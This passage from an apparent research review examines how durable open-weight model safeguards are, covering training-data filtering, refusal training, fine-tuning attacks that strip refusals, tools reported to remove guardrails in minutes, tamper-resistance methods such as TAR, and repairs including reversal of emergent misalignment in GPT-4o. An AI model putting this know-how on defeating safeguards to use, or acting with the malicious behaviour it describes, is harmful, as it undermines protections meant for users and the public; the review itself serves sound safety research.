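The result has limits as a measure of durability. The attack ended at ten thousand steps, so that figure is not a measured breaking point. O'Brien and colleagues also describe the outcome as resistance without giving a recovery fraction. On the multiple-choice test, the filtered model started only 7.6 points behind the unfiltered one, so regaining four points would look like a small change on a graph but would be a recovery fraction of 0.53. The four fine-tuning runs all used the same learning rate, and Casper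 and colleagues warn that defences which hold against some attacks can fail against others. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could probably recover more capability from their models than the ones they ran.

### Leaving out single tokens

Useful and unwanted material often appear in the same document. A news report about a war may contain two sentences on the disease spreading there, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop all of it. Even short passages can teach a model a good deal. The early language model GPT-2 learned basic French even though its training documents were in English, apparently from French phrases quoted in them.

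Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered tokens instead of documents. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. To get labels, they recorded which tokens activated medical features inside an existing model, then trained a smaller and cheaper classifier to predict those labels. In one version of the method, the model still reads a medical token but never learns to predict it. Ordinary training adds up the loss for every token. Here the sum skips those that the classifier has marked:

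L = −Σ (1 − *m*ᵢ) · log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if token *x*ᵢ is medical and 0 otherwise. In the stricter version, called token removal, a blank placeholder also replaces the medical token, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and measured how much filtering weakened each one. At the largest size, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to using about a 30th of the computation. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

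However, how little a model knows does not by itself determine how hard it is to teach. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical research papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles activations, and a model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. Undoing token removal therefore took about nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, although token removal had set the model back by a factor more than 200 times as large.

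Document filtering's 1.5-fold advantage is also far below the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differ in model size, subject, comparison method and definition of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues asked the model factual questions, whereas Rathi and Radford measured how well it predicted research papers. A model can get better at predicting papers partly by learning how they are written, which takes less text than learning what they report. Rathi and Radford also searched for the learning rate at which each model recovered fastest. Their figures may therefore overstate how quickly medical knowledge returns, while those of O'Brien and colleagues may overstate how well filtering withstands further training.

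### Confining a subject to weights that the developer deletes

Every filter misses some unwanted material, and a developer who wants to catch nearly all of it has to accept many false alarms. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were targets. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), is meant to work even when the classifier misses some documents. They used it to train the small Wikipedia model whose reserved biology weights they then set to zero.

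The reserved part was one of each layer's 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. The researchers left 90% of the non-biology articles unlabelled, and training on those could change any weight. If an unlabelled article contained some biology, training on that biology still tended to change the reserved weights rather than the others, because the model was already using them for biology.

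Shilov and colleagues measured this effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, where they knew exactly which text was which. They reserved weights for Spanish in a model of 64 million weights but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they had zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio leakage:

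leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

If a filter missed the same fifth, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model would learn from everything that got through. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but all of these models are far smaller than any in commercial use.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model read about 137 million tokens of biology, which was 3.7% of its 3.7 billion training tokens. Restoring the subject after SGTM took 92 million tokens, about two thirds as much. The control trained without the biology articles needed nearly as many, so SGTM added little resistance beyond filtering. Even that small difference may be partly due to the SGTM model being slightly weaker in general. When the researchers stopped a filtered model's training early to make it equally weak, the two models relearned biology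 at the same pace in the later stages. The main benefit of SGTM is therefore that it removes more of the subject than filtering does when the labels are poor. It also reduced general performance by as much as losing about 5% of the training computation would.

### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Filtering withholds examples of a subject but doesn't train the model to do badly at it. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi did both. They removed the most medical documents, which held 20% of the corpus's tokens, and kept the most medical quarter of those as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the negative examples, at three to five times the usual learning rate.

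Gradient ascent after training tends to wreck a model, as Xu and colleagues found with Yi-6B. It did much less damage during pretraining, probably because 50 steps of ordinary learning followed each step of gradient ascent and repaired the damage. In a model with 1.03 billion weights, the loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than in a model with no filtering. The loss on correct answers to biology questions rose more, by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

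Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates to smooth the next one. In a small model, it made a large difference whether suppression and ordinary training shared these averages. When they did, medical loss was very high after pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and biology performance was ruined along with medicine. With separate averages, medical loss before fine-tuning was lower but resistance to the fine-tuning attack was at least as high, so a developer who compared only the loss before fine-tuning would have picked the wrong version.

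Glarou and Jaggi compared four defences under the same conditions. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

| Weights | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
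| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Only DETER became much harder to undo as the models grew. Token removal did less well here than in the test by its designers, Rathi and Radford. At 1.03 billion weights, undoing it took about 2.2 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's ratios imply about nine times as many at 1.8 billion. RMU also came closer to token removal than it did in their test, partly because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered.

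DETER's lead is less secure than the table suggests. When the researchers continued the attack well past the point of recovery, to 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining, models trained with token removal resisted improvement on medical questions as well as DETER did. Every method eventually failed, and even DETER, which lasted longest, did so after only 0.010% as many tokens as pretraining.

Replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biosecurity papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the filtered training data. Models trained this way seemed slightly slower to learn the real subject, but there was no convincing gain over filtering alone. Their scores on the biosecurity questions often rose, perhaps because even wrong texts about biology made them more familiar with its vocabulary.

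### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

All of these methods require the developer to decide on the removal before training, whereas distillation can start later. In experiments with Korean and arithmetic by Lee and colleagues, a fresh model trained on a control's outputs learned the missing skill as slowly as the control did. This suggests a way to repair shallow unlearning. The developer applies unlearning to a finished model until the subject no longer shows in its outputs, then trains a fresh model to imitate those outputs. The fresh model never inherits the weights in which the knowledge survived.

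Rathi and Radford report that the resulting model matches one trained only on harmless data. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that the tests covered only models of at most 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps. The method is also expensive, because training a fresh model on another model's outputs is a kind of pretraining. It makes most sense for a developer who already has a model that contains the unwanted subject and would otherwise have to filter the data and start again.

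### What prevention and recovery cost

A defence can be ten or twenty times stronger than another and still be cheap to undo. The attack on the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in pretraining:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, data-centre chips made by Nvidia, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the computing cost about $100. At the same speed per token, pretraining the model would have taken about 61,000 chip-hours and cost around $180,000, roughly 1,800 times as much.

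The speed of this attack also gives a rough estimate of how much computing time the other recoveries would take, because computing time grows approximately in proportion to the number of weights and the number of tokens.

| Experiment | Weights | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Time on one H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering (full length of the attack) | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 0.055% | 34 hours |
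| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | about 6 seconds |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 0.010% | about 2 minutes |
| Shilov and colleagues, SGTM | 254 million | 184 million, half of them biology | 5% | about 45 minutes |

Only the 34-hour figure was measured. The other times are probably too short, because small models use such chips less efficiently, but even if the true times were ten times longer, the computing required would not deter an attacker. DETER multiplied the attacker's work by twenty, which at this size raises the time from seconds to minutes.

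Casper and colleagues make the same point about filtering in general, writing that even if a model resists thousands of steps, the attack "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The price is consistent with the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, where 3,000 steps would cost about $30 at $3 per chip-hour. The time is more optimistic, since finishing that whole attack in half an hour would take 68 chips running at once. O'Brien and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Casper's paper, concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment, software and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

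Prevention also takes the developer little computation. Running the classifier as well as the word list took 0.83% of the training computation, about 15 times what the attack used. The developer has to do this only once, while each attacker has to run the attack separately. But once one attacker publishes a restored model, everyone else can download it.

Data may be the main expense in restoring a removed capability. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and infer that assembling good fine-tuning material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time. The money alone would be hundreds of times the cost of the computing. This estimate could be too high, because part of the $200,000 paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public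 database of medical research. It could also be too low, because those papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous instructions, which would be harder to find and check. Nobody has measured how the effort spent collecting such data affects how well fine-tuning works, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is a bottleneck at all.

The developer who filtered the data doesn't have this problem, because the filter has already identified the relevant texts. No version of the model ever had the capability, so there is no earlier checkpoint to go back to, but Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently. They suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. SGTM makes it easier to offer both, because a single training run produces the complete version before the zeroing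 and the restricted one after it. Whether a developer should keep the complete version depends on how likely it is to be stolen and whether the removal should be permanent.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone includes the fact in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when the abstract accompanied the question. Recovering the capability this way required finding the right paper but no change to the models' weights.

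Models with circuit breaking answered badly even with the abstract in the prompt, because the defence interferes with how a model processes the subject, whatever the source of the information. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also made the models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to direct manipulation of their activations. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the information that filtering removed.

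It is uncertain how much this matters outside the test. O'Brien and colleagues wrote the questions so that a person with no training could answer them easily from the abstract, so the models mostly had to read. The result doesn't show that a model without a background in virology could work out which of a thousand papers it needs, notice an error in one of them, or combine several into a plan. O'Brien and colleagues add that anyone who can look up the information with a search tool could do so without the model, so the model's contribution may be small. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their own field. They say the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, filtering would still reduce what a model with web access can do, but by less than the scores without an abstract suggest.

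The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database on the removed subject, but only for users the company trusts. The company can then restore the capability for individual users and remove it again by disconnecting the database. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because anyone who runs the model can connect it to any database.

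### Subjects, habits and larger models

Filtering training data seems to keep out knowledge but not habits such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and prompts with enough examples could also bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. Other experiments found that a model needs some exposure to toxic language to recognise and avoid it.

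Rathi and Radford could still teach models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones after filtering medicine out of their training data. After this refusal training, the models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered the ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Apparently, a model can learn this kind of refusal if it can distinguish an unfamiliar subject from a familiar one. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing between two branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily train one to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

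Filtering has also failed on some technical subjects. Casper and colleagues cite one test in which filtering made little difference to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and another in which it did not durably remove knowledge of narrow scientific topics. They cannot say why, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. Subjects such as cybersecurity pose a further problem because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

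Evidence from small models is mixed on how well filtering would work in large ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering set larger models back further, but undoing it took a smaller share of their original training computation. They also say filtering might start to work less well above some size, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. *Deep Ignorance* used the largest models in these experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they could answer about half of the original WMDP biosecurity questions, which left them weaker than other open models of the same size. The other experiments mainly measured how well models with fewer than two billion weights predict text about medicine or biology. None of them tested whether a person with a restored model could carry out dangerous work.

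## How durable are the safeguards trained into a model?

Most developers leave dangerous knowledge in the model and train it to refuse harmful requests. Undoing that training usually takes much less work than restoring knowledge that developers filtered out of the training data, because the model still has the knowledge.

### A small change near the end of training

Developers train models to refuse after pretraining, on a comparatively tiny dataset. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that this training also has only a small effect on each answer. When they gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the answers of the base version, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot",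 the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who open with such an apology seldom go on to help. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making that opening more likely.

To see where the two versions differed, the researchers compared their predictions at each position of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

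D = Σ *p*(*w*) · log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*))

Here *p*(*w*) is the chat version's probability that the next token is *w*, *q*(*w*) is the base version's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero where the two versions give the same probabilities. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

A change of this kind can look very effective, because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

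P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with a probability of 0.7 and, once it has started, finishes with a probability of 0.9. It then gives the full answer with a probability of 0.63. If training lowers the chance of starting to 0.01 but leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, that probability drops to 0.009, but anything that raises the chance of starting again makes the full answer likely again. Llama 2 came fairly close to this pattern. The chat version continued a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens were already in place, and in 57.0% when the first 40 were.

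Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway. When developers instead reward a model for its own good answers, it soon begins nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so training rarely corrects what would come after a harmful opening.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the chat version's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss on these examples was highest at the opening tokens, where the model assigned a high probability to a refusal, so the first updates changed the opening most. This is consistent with the view that fine-tuning is a thin wrapper around existing capabilities, although a change that affects only a few tokens may still involve many weights.

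### Losing a safeguard by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains no harmful examples. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model to summarise conversations, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries instead raised the share to 15.4%, and training it on school mathematics raised it to 3.3%. Google's Gemma started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9% after the same three kinds of training. A company therefore can't assume that a dataset that was harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

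The loss of safeguards is also easy to miss, because the model gets better at its new task. Llama 2's summarisation score rose from 25.5 to 51.7 in the same training that damaged its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of damage among the accident risks of open-weight models. It comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

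Training a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer makes its safeguards somewhat more durable. Qi, Panda and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer starts to comply with a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse. After training on them, Llama 2 continued a harmful reply in 4.5% of cases when given its first 40 tokens, down from 57.0%, and its general quality barely changed. It also lost less of its safety training when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safeguards. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reported that presenting the training material in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did, with most of that advantage persisting between the 20th and 100th tokens. This measures how far the suppression extends into an answer, which doesn't by itself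 show how much fine-tuning the refusals would survive.

Qi, Panda and colleagues had more success by adding a penalty during fine-tuning for changing the model's predictions at the first five tokens of a response. With the penalty, training on summaries left the share of harmful answers at 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good as without it. Even training on the 100 harmful examples raised the share only to 4.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can impose this penalty on every customer. The developer of an open-weight model can only recommend it, which may keep users from removing refusals by accident but won't stop those who want to remove them.

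### The falling price of removal

In May 2026 the Financial Times used a freely available tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. The newspaper reported on 25 May that this took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware (also published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The tool's creator told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and Meta declined to comment. The technique requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot easily use it on closed models such as Claude.

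Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already published. The creator of one tool for removing refusals said that people had altered more than 3,500 models with it since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. A few days later, on 31 May, the American broadcaster NPR reported that the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the same general technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Its report, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News), quotes the head of a security company as saying that work once done by senior specialists now runs on a $400 laptop.

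These counts show that altered models are common, but not how many people use them or for what purpose. One original can have dozens of altered versions, one person can download the same file many times, and the figure of 13 million comes from the tool's own creator. Some users have good reasons, such as security research or simulating an attack for police training. The press tests also don't establish whether the altered models' answers were correct.

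Safeguards are still harder to remove from the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so misuse of them is more likely to come from well-funded groups, at least until someone publishes an altered copy.

A safeguard that experts can remove in minutes may still be worth including. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical model of open-weight releases, compares a release with default safeguards to one with almost none. The benefit of the safeguards is δ · *m*, where *m* is the harm from opportunistic misuse and δ is the share of that harm the safeguards deter. The main drawback is that the model may refuse legitimate requests from people doing defensive work. If the benefit outweighs this drawback, the developer should include the safeguards even though a determined user can remove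 them. The press reports matter for this argument because δ probably shrinks as ready-made altered models become easier to find.

### Training against simulated attacks

A safeguard that survived fine-tuning would give developers more protection. The best-known attempt to build one is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR simulates the training that an attacker would do, whereas sharpness-aware unlearning protects against any small change to the weights.

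The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training. Each round of TAR then starts with a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps on a copy of the model. The developer measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less next time. After up to 750 rounds, the developer publishes the adjusted model. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise

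λ₁ · average over attacks of L(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L(retain, θ)

The first term is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, and the second is low when the model keeps its other abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 later steps would take a lot of computation, so TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates which way the shifted weights should move and moves the original weights that way.

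The results depended heavily on what the first term measured. When the researchers maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by maximising entropy, which means training the attacked model to spread its probability over many possible next tokens instead of concentrating it on the right one.

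They tested TAR on Llama 3 with eight billion weights, mostly against attacks of 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions from WMDP after fine-tuning, averaged over 26 variants, and accuracy on general subjects before any attack. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack | Recovery fraction | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
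| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | – | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 0.86 | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 0.17 | 54.7% |

On average, attackers recovered much less removed knowledge from TAR than from RMU, but TAR lowered general accuracy by nearly 13 points. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals, the safeguard that most models rely on. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

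### Tests by other researchers

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three attacks from the TAR paper, using the original code and published model. In the TAR paper's tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and one had partly succeeded, reaching about 45% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. The best run of each attack exceeded 60%, a recovery fraction of roughly three quarters or more. An attacker needs only one successful run, so the defence had failed against attacks it was supposed to withstand.

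They also fine-tuned the model on harmless biology that TAR was meant to preserve, and most of the supposedly removed knowledge came back. Like other unlearning methods, TAR had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Even before any attack, an early version of the TAR model was less safe than it looked. It scored no better than guessing on the standard test, but over 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. The designers' updated version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

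RepNoise, which scrambles a model's representations of harmful material, was no better at preserving refusals. Its designers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But in repeated runs at two of the three training speeds they had used, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as an unprotected one. Training on only 100 harmless examples also undid much of the protection.

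These re-tests covered two defences, while Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering attack. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 variants of the attack and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Under the most harmful attack on each model, every model scored above 0.74, and the unprotected models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

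Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with a built-in defence, including circuit breaking and TAR. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test even before tampering, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. About 0.08 of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences into three models. One of these, TAR, reduced the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Most of the other defences made almost no difference, and two of them nearly destroyed the Llama models' general knowledge without stopping attacks from making them harmful. In smaller trials, refusals were no harder to remove from models with 32 and 70 billion weights than from the eight-billion-weight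 versions.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps, with harmful material making up only 2% of the data. A tuned defence called Booster reduced harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was far less effective on another, and no tuned defence helped much against the full attack. This suggests the defences could be of some use against accidents, where a few bad examples end up in a company's training data. Without a defence, Llama 3 averaged 0.35 for harmfulness even after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data. Hossain and colleagues had searched for the most harmful result, though, so a typical company would probably do less damage.

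### What a durability claim should state

Safe manufacturers make such claims more carefully. Qi, Wei and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. A comparable claim about a model would specify which modifications the testers tried, how long they kept trying, how much the safeguard reduced the model's usefulness, and who ran the tests.

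The range of modifications tested matters because an average can hide a complete failure. An early version of the TAR paper reported the average result of 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same general approach on the same dataset. Only two were of the kind that TAR's designers already knew could break it. If 26 attacks left a model at 30% accuracy and two restored it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%. That looks like a success, but an attacker who tries several methods will end up with 65%. Developers should therefore report the worst result as well as the average. They should also test attacks that don't involve training, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that users can manipulate prompts or a model's internal representations with far fewer resources.

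The amount of fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand matters because the attacker, who acts after the developer has finished, decides how much to do. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current version claims only hundreds. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences and found that each was designed around a limited attacker, such as one who takes only a few steps or moves the weights only a short distance. They then applied six of the defences to four models and continued the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes over the data, at three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than at release. On one model at the highest speed, the six protected versions scored within 0.013 of the unprotected one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

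Any increase in harmfulness counts as "more harmful than at release", but the average increase was 0.372. The only real exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout. Extra training steps are easy to add, so a result at one fixed number of steps is weak evidence of durability. A curve of harmfulness against training steps would show whether the defence was still working when the test stopped or had already begun to fail.

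A model can become less useful both when a developer adds a safeguard and when an attacker removes it. TAR's low general scores would mean a worse model for every honest user. Losses caused by an attack help the developer, and some defences are designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's other abilities. Tests that ignore these losses can exaggerate the danger. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much knowledge a model could lose, one attack on Qwen3-8B produced a model that looked very harmful but would have been of little practical help to a criminal, because its general knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%.

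Defences tend to do better in tests by their designers than in tests by outsiders. Hossain and colleagues note that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while Casper and colleagues give several hundred as the best result in outside tests. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because designers know which attacks they built the defence for and have less reason than a rival to keep looking for an attack that works.

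Unless the developer gives them early access, outside researchers can test an open-weight model only after its weights are public. The release is irreversible by then, so the developer runs most of the tests that could prevent it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers had comprehensively tested how dangerous their models would be without safeguards. In May 2026, a person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. If those mitigations include trained refusals, the assessment should also cover the model with the refusals removed, because someone may post that version online within hours of the release.

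## Can a lost safeguard be put back?

A developer who still controls a model can often restore its lost refusals within minutes. It is harder to make the model behave like the original in every situation, and harder still to verify that it does. In a typical case, a company sells fine-tuning on its own servers and finds that a customer's data, harmful or not, has weakened a model's refusals. The company can load an earlier checkpoint, repeat some safety training, add a stored weight difference, or put a filter around the model without changing its weights.

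### Loading an earlier checkpoint

Only loading a checkpoint restores the exact original weights, but it also discards everything the model has learned since. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 to write database queries. Its score on that task rose from 14.9 to 99.4, while the share of harmful requests it answered rose from zero to 15.4%. Returning to the checkpoint from before fine-tuning would reverse both changes. A customer who still wanted the model to write database queries would have to pay for the training again, and using the same data would probably weaken the safeguard again.

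The developer also needs a checkpoint from before the damage, and so has to know roughly when the damage happened. Rolling back a deployed product also depends on how the company is organised.

### Repeating safety training

Zhang and colleagues wanted to restore the refusals without losing the new skill. They collected 256 harmful instructions and had the original Llama 2 write a refusal to each. An algorithm then searched for the example that would make the repaired model behave most like the original on harmful requests and most like the fine-tuned version on the customer's task. It picked a short refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. The researchers trained the damaged models on this one example for ten passes.

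The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three other models answered. The first three rows give results after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and the last three give results after fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.02 |
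| Mistral 7B, harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 1.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 1.05 |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 1.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, summaries | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 1.08 |

On Llama 2, the repair took about a minute of computing on one chip, while seven other methods took between two minutes and two and a half hours. The model kept its score of 99.4 on database queries, and its general knowledge score hardly moved. The repair used ten examples on GPT-4.1 only because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't accept fewer. It also worked on models damaged with 1,000 harmful examples.

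One example is enough because different refusals change the weights in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the strength of the gradient from a single refusal, depending on the model. The gradient from one general refusal also overlapped heavily with the average gradient from the whole set and pointed almost opposite to the gradient from harmful training. This fits the finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

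The choice of example still matters. General refusals reduced Llama 2's share of harmful answers from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Adding more examples improved safety very little and noticeably lowered the score on the customer's task.

Breaking a safeguard is as cheap as repairing it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which breaking a GPT model's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20. Whoever trains the model last therefore decides whether it refuses, so a repair is secure only while the developer controls all later training.

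### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change much more than refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated whether training on good examples could reverse it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

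Researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. That is 140 examples, although their paper gives 120 at this point and 200 in a summary table. On any of these counts, reversing the misalignment took 2% to 3.3% as many examples as causing it.

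Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after the same number of steps. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from an unrelated subject seem to stop the misbehaviour from spreading without fully correcting the original habit. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

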